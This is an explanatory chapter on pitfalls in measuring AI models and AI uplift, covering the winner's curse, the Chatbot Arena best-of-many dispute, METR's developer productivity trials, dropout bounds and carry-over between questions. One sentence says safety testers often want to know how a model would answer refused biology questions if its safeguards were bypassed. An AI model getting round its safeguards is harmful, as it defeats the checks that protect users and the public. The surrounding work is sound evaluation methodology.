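Regression to the mean can also distort attempts to make two tests equally hard. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure as closely as possible to build a new test set, and classifiers scored lower on it. One possible explanation was that developers had gradually tuned their classifiers to the old test.

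To keep the new images comparable to the old ones, the researchers had matched them on *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who agree that an image fits its label. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that an image's measured frequency depends partly on chance, because only a limited number of people judge each image.

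Chance error in the measured frequencies matters here because the two sets of images came from different pools. Suppose the true average is 70% in the old pool and 50% in the new one, and r is 0.8 in both. An old image with a measured frequency of 80% has an expected true frequency of 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 78%. A new image with the same measurement has an expected true frequency of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74%, so it is probably a worse fit for its label and harder to classify. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that this bias explained most of the drop in accuracy.

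Matching people on a test score can also cause regression to the mean. If a human uplift study pairs novices and experts who got the same score on a first test, the matched novices were probably lucky and the matched experts unlucky. The experts will do better than the novices on the next test, even if AI helps both groups equally.

### The winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of several models also selects on an extreme score. The best score is probably due in part to good luck, so the chosen model tends to score lower on a new test. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

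Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each takes a test of 500 items with independent errors. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 73%, even though the model that gets it is no better than the others. If the models tend to fail the same items, part of the sampling error is common to all of them, and their scores differ less.

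A developer who tries ten useless safety updates on the refusal test and keeps the best would see a rise of about 2 points if the test has 1,000 requests and about 7 points if it has 100. The winner's curse alone is therefore unlikely to produce the full 12 points, but it could exaggerate a smaller real effect.

*VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong et al., 2026) measured the winner's curse in automated engineering. A coding model repeatedly rewrote the harness around a fixed video model and compared each new version's score on a validation set with the best score so far. In one run, the best validation score rose by 8.5 points, but accuracy on 2,250 unseen questions rose by only 5.0 points. The difference came partly from luck and partly from reusing the same validation questions, which let the coding model fit the harness to them.

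The winning version's lucky score also made it harder for better versions to replace it. Luck had raised that score by about 1 point on average, so an equally good new version would typically score about 1 point lower. Among discarded versions that the researchers also tested on unseen questions, 37% did better on those questions than the winner that had beaten them.

In two runs with the same settings, the coding model tried giving the video model more frames. The change gained ten correct answers in one run and lost ten in the other. After the loss, the coding model recorded in its notes that the idea was exhausted and never raised the number of frames again. Across 12 runs, the final versions that used more frames averaged 67.6% on unseen questions, compared with 64.9% for the others.

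### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it let developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they released. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

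Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also proved that if the measurements contain any noise, the expected highest score among several equally good versions is above their true score.

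The size of this bias is more disputed. Singh and colleagues calculate that with 3,000 votes per version, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Their formula for the expected excess of the best of N identical versions is

6.3 × √(2 ln N)

which gives about 18 points for 50 versions. The formula is an approximation that runs high for so few versions, and a more exact calculation gives about 14. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, puts the effect at about 11 points in its reply. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who could keep the higher score would still benefit from the noise.

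*The Leaderboard Illusion* assumes that the versions really differ in order to reach its larger figures. It reports gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions to vary. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing a truly better version is not a bias, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

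The regression formula can estimate how much of a winner's lead is real quality and how much is luck. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the winner is about 56 points above average. With a standard error of 6.3 points, r is 400 / (400 + 40), or 0.91, so about nine-tenths of the winner's lead would remain in a new test. Arena is right that most of this gain would be real, at least for winning votes on its site.

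Even a real gain in votes may not carry over to other tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena replies that ArenaHard uses a model judge and does not represent votes on the live site.

Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions. Arena says that its rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first responses did not address the concern that developers could publish only the best of dozens of scores. Without the other scores, readers can't tell how many attempts a high ranking took.

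Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes help because they did not influence which version was chosen for release. If Arena pools them with 3,000 old votes, however, an 11-point excess due to luck would fall only to about 7 points, whereas a score from the new votes alone would have no excess. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every version's score and limiting how many versions a developer may test at once, for example to three.

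### Measuring again after the choice

The simplest safeguard is to use one set of measurements to choose cases and another to judge them. A developer who trains a model on the skills tested by the 450 items it failed should first run the old model on those items again. If the old model now solves 28% and the trained model solves 40%, the training accounts for only 12 of the 40 points of apparent improvement.

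An immediate retest may not remove all the regression to the mean. Campbell and Stanley describe pupils who fail a classroom exam, take a standard test soon afterwards, receive coaching, and take another version of the test three months later. A pupil who was ill or distracted during the exam may still be ill or distracted during the first standard test. Suppose exam scores correlate 0.8 with scores on the first test and 0.5 with scores on the later one. If the mean is 10 each time, pupils who scored 7 on the exam average 7.6 on the first test and 8.5 on the later one, a gain of 0.9 even if the coaching had no effect. Similarly, if a server fault caused some of a model's failures, a baseline rerun during the same fault will still be too low. The developer should repeat the baseline on different days and run the old model again alongside the new one.

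When the subjects are people, the control group should come from the same selected pool as the treatment group. Suppose a human uplift study recruits the lowest-scoring programmers on a large test, who averaged 40 points, and randomly gives half of them an AI assistant. On a second test, the group with the assistant averages 55 and the group without it averages 48. Regression to the mean would raise both groups' scores equally, so the assistant's effect is 7 points, not the full 15-point gain. A control group of average programmers would not have the same upward drift.

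*Sample splitting* applies the same principle to a single set of data. With ten models and 500 items, a developer can pick the winner on 250 random items and report its score on the other 250. As with any holdout set, this works only if the developer doesn't choose again after seeing that score. Halving the number of items raises the standard error from about 2 points to about 3 and makes the developer less likely to pick the truly best model.

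*Shrinkage* uses all the items and instead corrects the scores by pulling each one towards the group's average. Suppose the ten models' scores average 70% and have a standard deviation of 3 points, while noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 2. The variance from real differences is 9 − 4 = 5, so r is 5/9, or 0.56. A winning model that scored 75% gets a corrected score of 70 + 0.56 × 5 = 72.8%. If the scores varied no more than noise alone would produce, r would be zero and every model's corrected score would be 70%.

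With only ten models, the estimate of r is uncertain. Shrinkage also assumes that the models belong to one group with a roughly bell-shaped spread of ability, so it can lower the estimate for an exceptional model too much. It also requires the scores of the models that weren't selected, which outsiders don't have when a developer publishes only the top scorer's result.

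## Selection and dropout

A comparison can also mislead because of who takes part in it and who leaves. Three separate problems are easy to confuse here.

*Selection*, in Campbell and Stanley's sense, means that the groups differ before the treatment starts. Suppose keen programmers finish 70% of a set of tasks and other programmers finish 50%, with or without AI. If people choose their own group, keen programmers might make up 80% of the AI group but only 20% of the other. The AI group would then finish 66% of the tasks and the other group 54%, so the AI tool would seem to add 12 points even though it has no effect. Random assignment prevents this, apart from chance differences.

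An *unrepresentative sample* threatens external validity. Suppose AI raises keen programmers' completion rate by 10 points and everyone else's by 2. A randomised trial that recruits only keen programmers correctly finds an effect of 10 points, but in a company where half the programmers are keen, the average effect is only 6 points.

*Dropout* happens after assignment and can make the randomised groups less comparable. If people without AI give up on the hardest tasks, researchers who analyse only finished tasks will compare easy tasks done without AI with a mixture of easy and hard tasks done with it.

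Dropout can explain the 12-point rise in the refusal test, but selection can't, because the developer uses the same requests both times. Suppose the update doesn't affect refusals but makes the model's other answers much longer. The model still refuses 620 of 1,000 requests and answers 380, but 162 of those answers now run past the time limit, and the harness discards them. It keeps all 620 refusals because they are short, so the refusal rate becomes 620 / 838, or 74%. A frozen control would not reveal the problem, because the old model writes short answers and still scores 62%.

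### METR's first developer study

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Its 16 developers had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

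Because the coin assigned tasks instead of people, each developer worked both with and without AI, so a few fast developers could not all end up in one group. The researchers estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is noise. The percentage change in time is e<sup>β</sup> − 1. Over 246 finished tasks, it came to +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. AI made the developers slower. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

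The forecast F is in the equation because randomisation balances groups only approximately. The AI tasks were a little harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times gave a slowdown of 34%. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because the developers made them before the coin flip, so the assignment could not influence them.

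Dropout was small. The developers had promised to finish every assigned task, but they left 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.

The developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. Some of those 11 may have been too hard only without AI, and losing such tasks would make AI look slower than it is. The finished tasks were unevenly split, with 136 in the AI group and 110 in the other. If all 24 dropped tasks had been no-AI tasks, the original assignment would have been almost even, at 142 and 141. But chance can also easily explain the uneven split (p = 0.10). Becker and colleagues questioned the developers and reviewed the dropped tasks by hand, and found no sign that the assignment had influenced the decisions to drop them.

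For another 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the finished code by the end of the study, so the time for later corrections was missing. The researchers filled in the average for the task's group. To check this, they assumed an hour of corrections for every such task in one group and none in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown was 14% under one assumption and 23% under the other, so the missing times do not explain the slowdown.

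The main limit of METR's trial is its unusual sample. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* (2026) models what similar trials with other developers and projects might find. It assumes that their results vary about as much as those of trials in medicine and economics, and estimates only a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average. These percentages are rough because a single trial can't show how much results vary between trials. The analysis barely changes the estimate for METR's own 16 developers.

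### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, which had 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2025** | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
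| **Late 2025, returning developers** | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| **Late 2025, new developers** | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical of the 16, so the change from +19% to −18% may partly reflect who returned, not just half a year of AI progress.

METR found that more developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so the study lost people who expected the most from AI. Developers who joined could still avoid doing a particular task without AI by not submitting it, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had done so. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

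Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 80% on the other 20. Across all 100 tasks, AI cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 800, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the 20 tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but that lower pay probably contributed. Because both changed between the studies, the data can't show how much each mattered.

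Refusals and withheld tasks occur before the coin flip, so they make the sample unrepresentative but leave the comparison within it fair. Unfinished tasks are more damaging because some developers were less likely to finish a task when assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Suppose each group has 80 tasks that take 2 hours without AI and 20 that take 10 hours, and AI halves the time each task takes. The true averages are 3.6 hours without AI and 1.8 with it. If developers never finish the 20 long tasks without AI, the no-AI average falls to 2 hours, and AI seems to save 10% instead of 50%. METR's adjustment for forecast times would remove much of this bias only if the developers had foreseen which tasks would be long.

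### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its later estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up, because the missing work is the work on which AI would help most. If a share m of the work is missing, then

true saving = (1 − m) × saving in the study + m × saving on the missing work

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and estimated that AI saved 6% across the whole sample. If a quarter of the work is missing and AI saves 30% on it, the true saving is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 30 = 12%. Leaving other biases aside, METR's argument fails only if AI saves less than 6% on the missing work.

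The argument depends on whether developers can tell where AI will help most. In the first trial, they were badly wrong about the average effect but fairly good at ranking tasks. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest time savings (at least 33%), and the slowdown grew steadily as the expected saving shrank. TFD found a similar pattern in the later data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This evidence is weaker because TFD tried several cut-offs, preferred one that gave a large difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

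Developers may also refuse to give up AI for reasons other than speed. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed most of them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If developers withhold tedious tasks because AI makes them more pleasant, the withheld tasks may not be the ones on which AI saves the most time.

Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers in the later trial said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. If the work done with AI was worse, they saved some of the time by doing a less thorough job. Some ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. The pay cut may have driven away developers with better-paid alternatives, and nobody knows whether AI helps those developers more or less than it helps others.

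This kind of "lower bound" also doesn't account for sampling error. The interval for new developers extends to a 9% slowdown, so the −4% may be too favourable to AI by chance alone.

METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, mainly because forecasts did predict relative gains in the first trial. The size of the bias is much harder to estimate. TFD makes a rough calculation that assumes half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data, including one developer with an estimated saving of 25%. Under these assumptions, the overall saving is 20%. TFD chose them to favour a large effect, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could matter and is not an estimate of the true saving.

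### New designs and later results

METR proposed six ways to continue the research. Each of them avoids some of the selection problems but has limits of its own.

| Proposal | What it improves | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people agree to work without AI and finish their tasks | A short trial misses skills that people learn slowly |
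| Assigning developers instead of tasks | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | Some must give up AI completely, so more may refuse to join, and estimates are less precise |
| Giving everyone a fixed task | Developers can't choose the tasks | The task may not resemble their usual work |
| Observing ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | People who use AI a lot differ from people who don't |
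| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
| Testing AI agents on their own | No human participants can drop out | The test doesn't measure how much AI helps people |

In May 2026, METR reported a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted that the effect was so large. The developers in its first trial had believed they were about 20% faster with AI tools when they were 19% slower, so self-reports are weak evidence for the size of an effect.

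The survey asked about value, which can differ greatly from time saved. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, METR distinguishes AI's effects on the tasks people did before, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work. For example, a developer may use AI to finish a 20-hour task in 2 hours. That is a 90% saving on the task, but AI did not free up 18 hours if the developer would not have done the task without it.

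METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had to refuse the study to avoid working without one. But the pilot only compares two models on one task, so it can't show how much faster either model made people than they would have been without AI.

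### Runs that crash, time out or hit a limit

Tests of models lose data when a run crashes, exceeds a time limit or stops in the middle of an answer. The tester then has to choose between dropping the run and counting it as a failure, and the choice can reverse a ranking:

| | Finished runs | Tasks solved | Score on finished runs | Score with lost runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 150 of 200 | 105 | 70% | 52.5% |
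| **Agent B** | 190 of 200 | 114 | 60% | 57% |

If the tester drops lost runs, Agent A looks better than Agent B, perhaps because Agent A ran out of time on the hardest tasks. A buyer who needs all 200 tasks done within the time limit should prefer Agent B.

How a tester should treat an unfinished run depends on why it didn't finish. If the agent ran out of time and its users would face the same time limit, the run is a failure. If the tester's server broke down, the tester should repeat the run. Repeating a run is unfair if the agent caused the crash, for instance by using too much memory, because the tester would discard the agent's bad attempts and keep a lucky one.

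Refusals need separate treatment. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 biology questions and answers 48 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 48% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the tester drops them. The first figure is how often an ordinary user gets a correct answer, and the second is the model's accuracy when it answers. Neither shows how well the model would do on the 40 questions it refused if somebody got around its safeguards, which is often what a safety tester wants to know.

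In their study of self-training with a frozen control, Xu and colleagues found that a length limit could make distillation, their most effective method, seem to destroy more of a model's existing abilities than any other method. The small model learned from a stronger model's long answers and began to write long answers too. Under a fixed limit on the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), the share of its answers that were cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. If every cut-off answer counts as wrong, the model can't score above 34.7%, however good its mathematics is.

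Dropping the cut-off answers would not have fixed the comparison, because the finished answers probably come from easier problems that need less working. Xu and colleagues recorded the share of cut-off answers at every stage of training and left distillation out of their comparison of lost abilities. Raising the limit helps but may not be enough, since 36% to 46% of the distilled models' answers in their tests on competition problems still exceeded a limit of 8,192 tokens.

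A cut-off answer can also be a real failure. When Xu and colleagues trained the model by rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of its own attempts, all three runs on competition problems ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. Between 76% and 100% of its answers then hit the length limit, and a higher limit would only have produced more repetition. Testers need to read some of the cut-off answers before deciding whether the limit caused the failures.

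### Analysis by original assignment

Participants don't always use the treatment they are assigned. In *analysis by original assignment*, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, but it measures the effect of offering the treatment rather than using it.

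In METR's first trial, developers were free to ignore AI on the tasks where METR allowed it, and in a sample of 44 screen recordings they did so 16.4% of the time. Those tasks still count as AI tasks, so the 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing AI. If permission makes no difference when a developer doesn't use AI, and the recordings are typical, dividing the estimated effect β by 0.836, the share of tasks with AI use, gives a slowdown of about 23% on tasks where developers did use it. Comparing the tasks on which developers chose AI with all the others would not give a fair estimate, because developers may choose AI for difficult tasks.

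In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet access and AI models for eight weeks of laboratory work based on the steps for making a virus. AI did not help with the main outcome, which was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

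In total, 25 participants left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. The results for one of the core tasks, growing human cells, depend on whether the analysis includes them:

| | With AI | Without AI | Gap | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone assigned** | 68.8% of 77 | 55.3% of 76 | 13.5 points | 0.059 |
| **Regular attenders only** | 79.7% of 64 | 62.5% of 64 | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

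AI has a significant effect at the usual 0.05 threshold only in the second row. That row covers people who kept attending, and having AI may have partly affected who did. The groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12, which is reassuring but does not prove that they lost similar people. AI might have kept struggling participants from leaving, while struggling participants without it left. Hong and colleagues based their main results on everyone assigned to a group.

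A similar problem arises when participants must complete one task before attempting the next. In one study, participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. More participants with AI than without it got that far, and the additional ones may have been less skilled on average. Comparing success rates only among those who attempted virus production could therefore understate AI's benefit. Calculating each group's rate over everyone originally assigned to it avoids this bias.

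### Bounds on the missing results

Analyzing people by their original assignment still requires an outcome for every person. If some outcomes are missing, researchers can calculate the range of effects consistent with the data.

Suppose a human uplift study randomly assigns 100 people to work with AI and 100 to work without it. In the AI group, 90 people finish the study and 54 of them succeed at the task. In the other group, 72 finish and 27 of them succeed. Among those who finish, the success rates are 60% and 37.5%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. That gap may be misleading, because the 18 additional people who finish with AI may differ from the rest.

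*Worst-case bounds* cover every possible outcome for the people who left. The success rate with AI could be anywhere from 54%, if all 10 missing people would have failed, to 64%, if all would have succeeded. Without AI, where 28 people are missing, it could be anywhere from 27% to 55%. The effect is therefore between 54 − 55 = −1 point and 64 − 27 = 37 points. This range is 38 points wide, which is the sum of the two dropout rates.

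*Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee, are usually narrower because they add an assumption: that AI may keep some people in the study but never drives anyone out. Everyone who would finish without AI would then also finish with it. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, about 72 of the 90 people who finish with AI are of this kind, and the other 18 finish only because they have AI. Nobody can tell which 18 they are, so the calculation tries both extremes:

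- If all 18 succeeded, the other 72 include 54 − 18 = 36 successes, or 50%. The effect is 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 points.
- If all 18 failed, the other 72 include all 54 successes, or 75%. The effect is 75 − 37.5 = 37.5 points.

The upper Lee bound is slightly above the worst-case maximum of 37 points. This is not a contradiction, because the two methods describe different people:

| Method | Effect of AI | People it describes | Main assumption about dropout |
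|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | 22.5 points | Those who finished in each group | Dropout has nothing to do with success |
| Missing people as failures | 27 points | Everyone assigned | Nobody who left would have succeeded |
| Lee bounds | 12.5 to 37.5 points | Those who would finish with or without AI | AI never causes anyone to leave |
| Worst-case bounds | −1 to +37 points | Everyone assigned | None |

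All four rely on random assignment. None of these figures includes sampling error, which is large in groups this small. The 95% interval around the 22.5-point gap extends about 15 points either way, so the lower Lee bound of 12.5 points does not rule out an effect of zero.

Lee bounds assume that the treatment doesn't make some people leave and others stay. This assumption can fail if some novices leave because an AI model keeps giving them wrong instructions, while others stay because it helps them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the Lee bounds for growing cells among regular attenders are narrow, about 16.4 to 17.7 points, because the groups lost almost equal shares. But the losses could also be equal if AI made some people leave and an equal number stay. Worst-case bounds on the effect if everyone had attended regularly run from about −2 to +30 points.

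Worst-case bounds also require an outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value. They would not work for METR's unfinished no-AI tasks, since such a task might have taken 5 hours or 500. Lee bounds can work with times, by removing the longest or the shortest tasks from the group that finished more. Neither method can account for developers who never joined or tasks they never submitted, because both cover only what the researchers randomly assigned.

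Collecting more of the missing outcomes narrows the range without further assumptions. In the example above, suppose the researchers persuade 20 of the 28 people who dropped out of the no-AI group to take the final test, and 6 of them succeed. The success rate in that group is then between 33% and 41%, and the worst-case bounds on the effect narrow to 13 and 31 points.

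## Interference between treatments and between runs

Researchers who compare two groups normally assume that each subject's result depends only on that subject and the treatment it received. *Interference* breaks this assumption in three ways.

*Multiple-treatment interference* occurs when one subject gets several treatments and an earlier one affects the result recorded for a later one. *Spillover* occurs when one subject's treatment affects another subject's result. *Unauthorised AI use* occurs when people in the control group of a human uplift study use AI against the rules.

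| | In tests of models | In studies of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-treatment interference** | A safety update works differently because of an earlier update | A participant uses a method learned from AI on a later task without AI |
| **Spillover** | An agent copies a solution that another agent left in a shared workspace | A participant with AI passes its answers to a colleague without it |
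| **Unauthorised AI use** | – | A control participant asks a chatbot at home |

Multiple-treatment interference and spillover need different remedies. Separating participants stops them from swapping answers, for example, but doesn't address their use of a chatbot at home. Files from an earlier run count as multiple-treatment interference if the same agent left them and as spillover if another agent did. Starting each run in a clean workspace prevents both.

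Multiple-treatment interference is an external threat on the 1963 list because the measured effect may be real but hold only for subjects with the same history of treatments. Campbell and Stanley cite a memory experiment from the 1890s, in which Jost had a professor learn 80 lists of nonsense syllables. Spreading practice out worked better than concentrating it. Later research found no such advantage for people learning very unfamiliar material for the first time.

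### Questions in the same conversation

When testers ask a model many questions in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 models whose weights are public. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong filled in the model's first answer as "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in the other, then compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" to the second question. Because the copies differed only in that one word, it must have caused any change in the second answer. Across 3,600 question pairs, a first answer of "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for some pairs and less likely for others.

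Carry-over seems especially strong for refusals. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave three open models conversations made up of requests from safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, the models refused 90% of requests that followed a refusal and 33% of those that followed an answer. The gap was much smaller for trivia questions, where 44% of answers were wrong after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

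Part of these gaps probably comes from the questions themselves. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request for a poison recipe would probably refuse a similar request anyway. The effect weakened when they shuffled the topics, but an earlier answer may also have less influence after a change of topic. The gaps therefore don't show how much a refusal by itself makes another refusal more likely.

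Carry-over could produce the whole 12-point rise in the refusal test. Suppose the model refuses 62% of requests when each one starts a new conversation, as in the first test. Before the second test, an engineer changes the harness so that all the requests go into one conversation. A refusal now raises the chance of refusing the next request by 25 points, to 87%, and an answer lowers it by 25 points, to 37%. Refusals are more common than answers, so the increases outweigh the decreases. The refusal rate p settles where

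p = 0.87p + 0.37(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.74. The update has had no effect. A frozen control in the new harness would reveal this, because it would also score 74%.

A frozen control would not reveal the problem if both tests used one long conversation. With the same 25-point carry-over, a model that refuses 56% of separate requests would score 62% in that conversation, and a model that refuses 62% would score 74%. The update's effect would be 6 points for users who send a single request, but the test would show 12.

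The effect of question order varies between experiments. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude for several related probabilities and found that the order of the questions substantially changed both models' estimates. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) swapped two questions about the likely outcome of a game and found little difference in the predictions of OpenAI's o3. Testers can't tell in advance whether order will matter, so they should start a new conversation for every item unless they want to study long conversations. Armstrong also removed most of the carry-over by altering the models' internal calculations, but in two models this changed the answers to questions asked on their own.

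### Several updates to one model

Developers often apply one safety update on top of another. Suppose the original model refuses 62% of harmful requests, and the developer trains four versions of it:

| | Without update B | With update B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without update A** | 62% | 71% |
| **With update A** | 70% | 74% |

Update B adds 9 points to the original model but only 4 to a model that already has update A, perhaps because both updates teach the model to refuse the same requests. A developer who applies A first and measures after each step finds a gain of 8 points from A and 4 from B, while one who applies B first finds 9 from B and 3 from A. Each measurement is correct for the model that received the update, but another company that reads "update B adds 4 points" and applies B to a model without A may get a different gain.

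The order of training can also matter, since later training may undo some of what earlier training achieved. The 74% in the table is for a model that received A and then B. The developer has to train a fifth version to find out whether B and then A gives the same result.

### Restoring a saved copy

Campbell and Stanley listed multiple-treatment interference as a threat to validity because the effects of earlier treatments are "not usually erasable". Pupils, for example, can't unlearn a lesson so that a researcher can try another method on them. But a developer can usually remove the effects of update A from a stored model by loading the original weights before training update B.

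Researchers can eliminate order effects in tests of a model by restoring the same starting point before every task, whereas with people they can only balance the order of the tasks so that no treatment benefits from always coming last. For an agent, they must restore everything an earlier run could have changed, including its notes, its files, any installed software and any databases it used. A common method is to run each task in a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester creates from a saved image and deletes afterwards.

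Restoring the agent does not undo what it did outside the virtual machine. If an agent books a hotel room or sends an email, the booking and the email still exist when the next run starts. Earlier runs can also affect later ones through accounts. A chatbot account may store facts about its user, a shop may recommend products based on earlier visits, and a service may slow down or block an account after too many requests.

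Live websites can favour whichever agent goes first. Suppose two equally good agents each try the same 100 purchases on a live site, and each would complete 70 of them alone. The agent that goes first buys the last item in stock in 10 cases, so the other completes only 60. Letting each agent go first on a random half of the tasks makes the comparison fair, but both then complete about 65, which is still fewer than the 70 each would complete alone. Separate accounts would not solve this problem, because the agents compete for the same stock. The tester needs a replica of the shop that can be reset, or tasks that don't use anything up.

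Restoring the starting state before each task also removes effects that matter in ordinary use. An agent that keeps notes may work better or worse after a month in the same office, but a test that erases its notes before every task measures only how it performs without them.

### Balancing the order

People can't be restored, but researchers can *counterbalance* the order of treatments. In a study with two tasks, half the participants use AI on the first task and the other half use it on the second. Let b be the starting success rate, u the effect of AI, p the benefit of practice, and c the benefit that carries over from AI to a later task without it:

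| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| **AI first** | b + u | b + p + c |
| **AI second** | b | b + p + u |

Suppose each person does one task with AI and one without, and half of them start with AI. Let b be the baseline score, u the points AI adds, p the points practice adds to the second task, and c the points that carry over from using AI to a later task without it. The average score is b + u + p/2 with AI and b + p/2 + c/2 without it. The difference is u − c/2, so counterbalancing removes the effect of practice but leaves half of the carry-over. If AI adds 20 points and 8 of them carry over, the measured effect is only 16 points. Comparing only the first tasks gives the correct 20, but it uses half the data and compares different people. METR's developer trials, which assigned tasks rather than developers to each condition, could have understated AI's effect in the same way if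 developers learned methods from AI that they then used without it.

Switching between treatments can also exaggerate an effect. Campbell and Stanley discuss a factory study by Kerr that compared 56 days with music to 51 days without. They note that Hawaiian music might affect workers differently when it is a one-day change than when it plays every day.

With more than two treatments, researchers can use a *Latin square*, in which each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column. Campbell and Stanley's example works for a study of four AI assistants:

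| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 3 | Assistant 4 |
| **Group B** | Assistant 2 | Assistant 4 | Assistant 1 | Assistant 3 |
| **Group C** | Assistant 3 | Assistant 1 | Assistant 4 | Assistant 2 |
| **Group D** | Assistant 4 | Assistant 3 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 1 |

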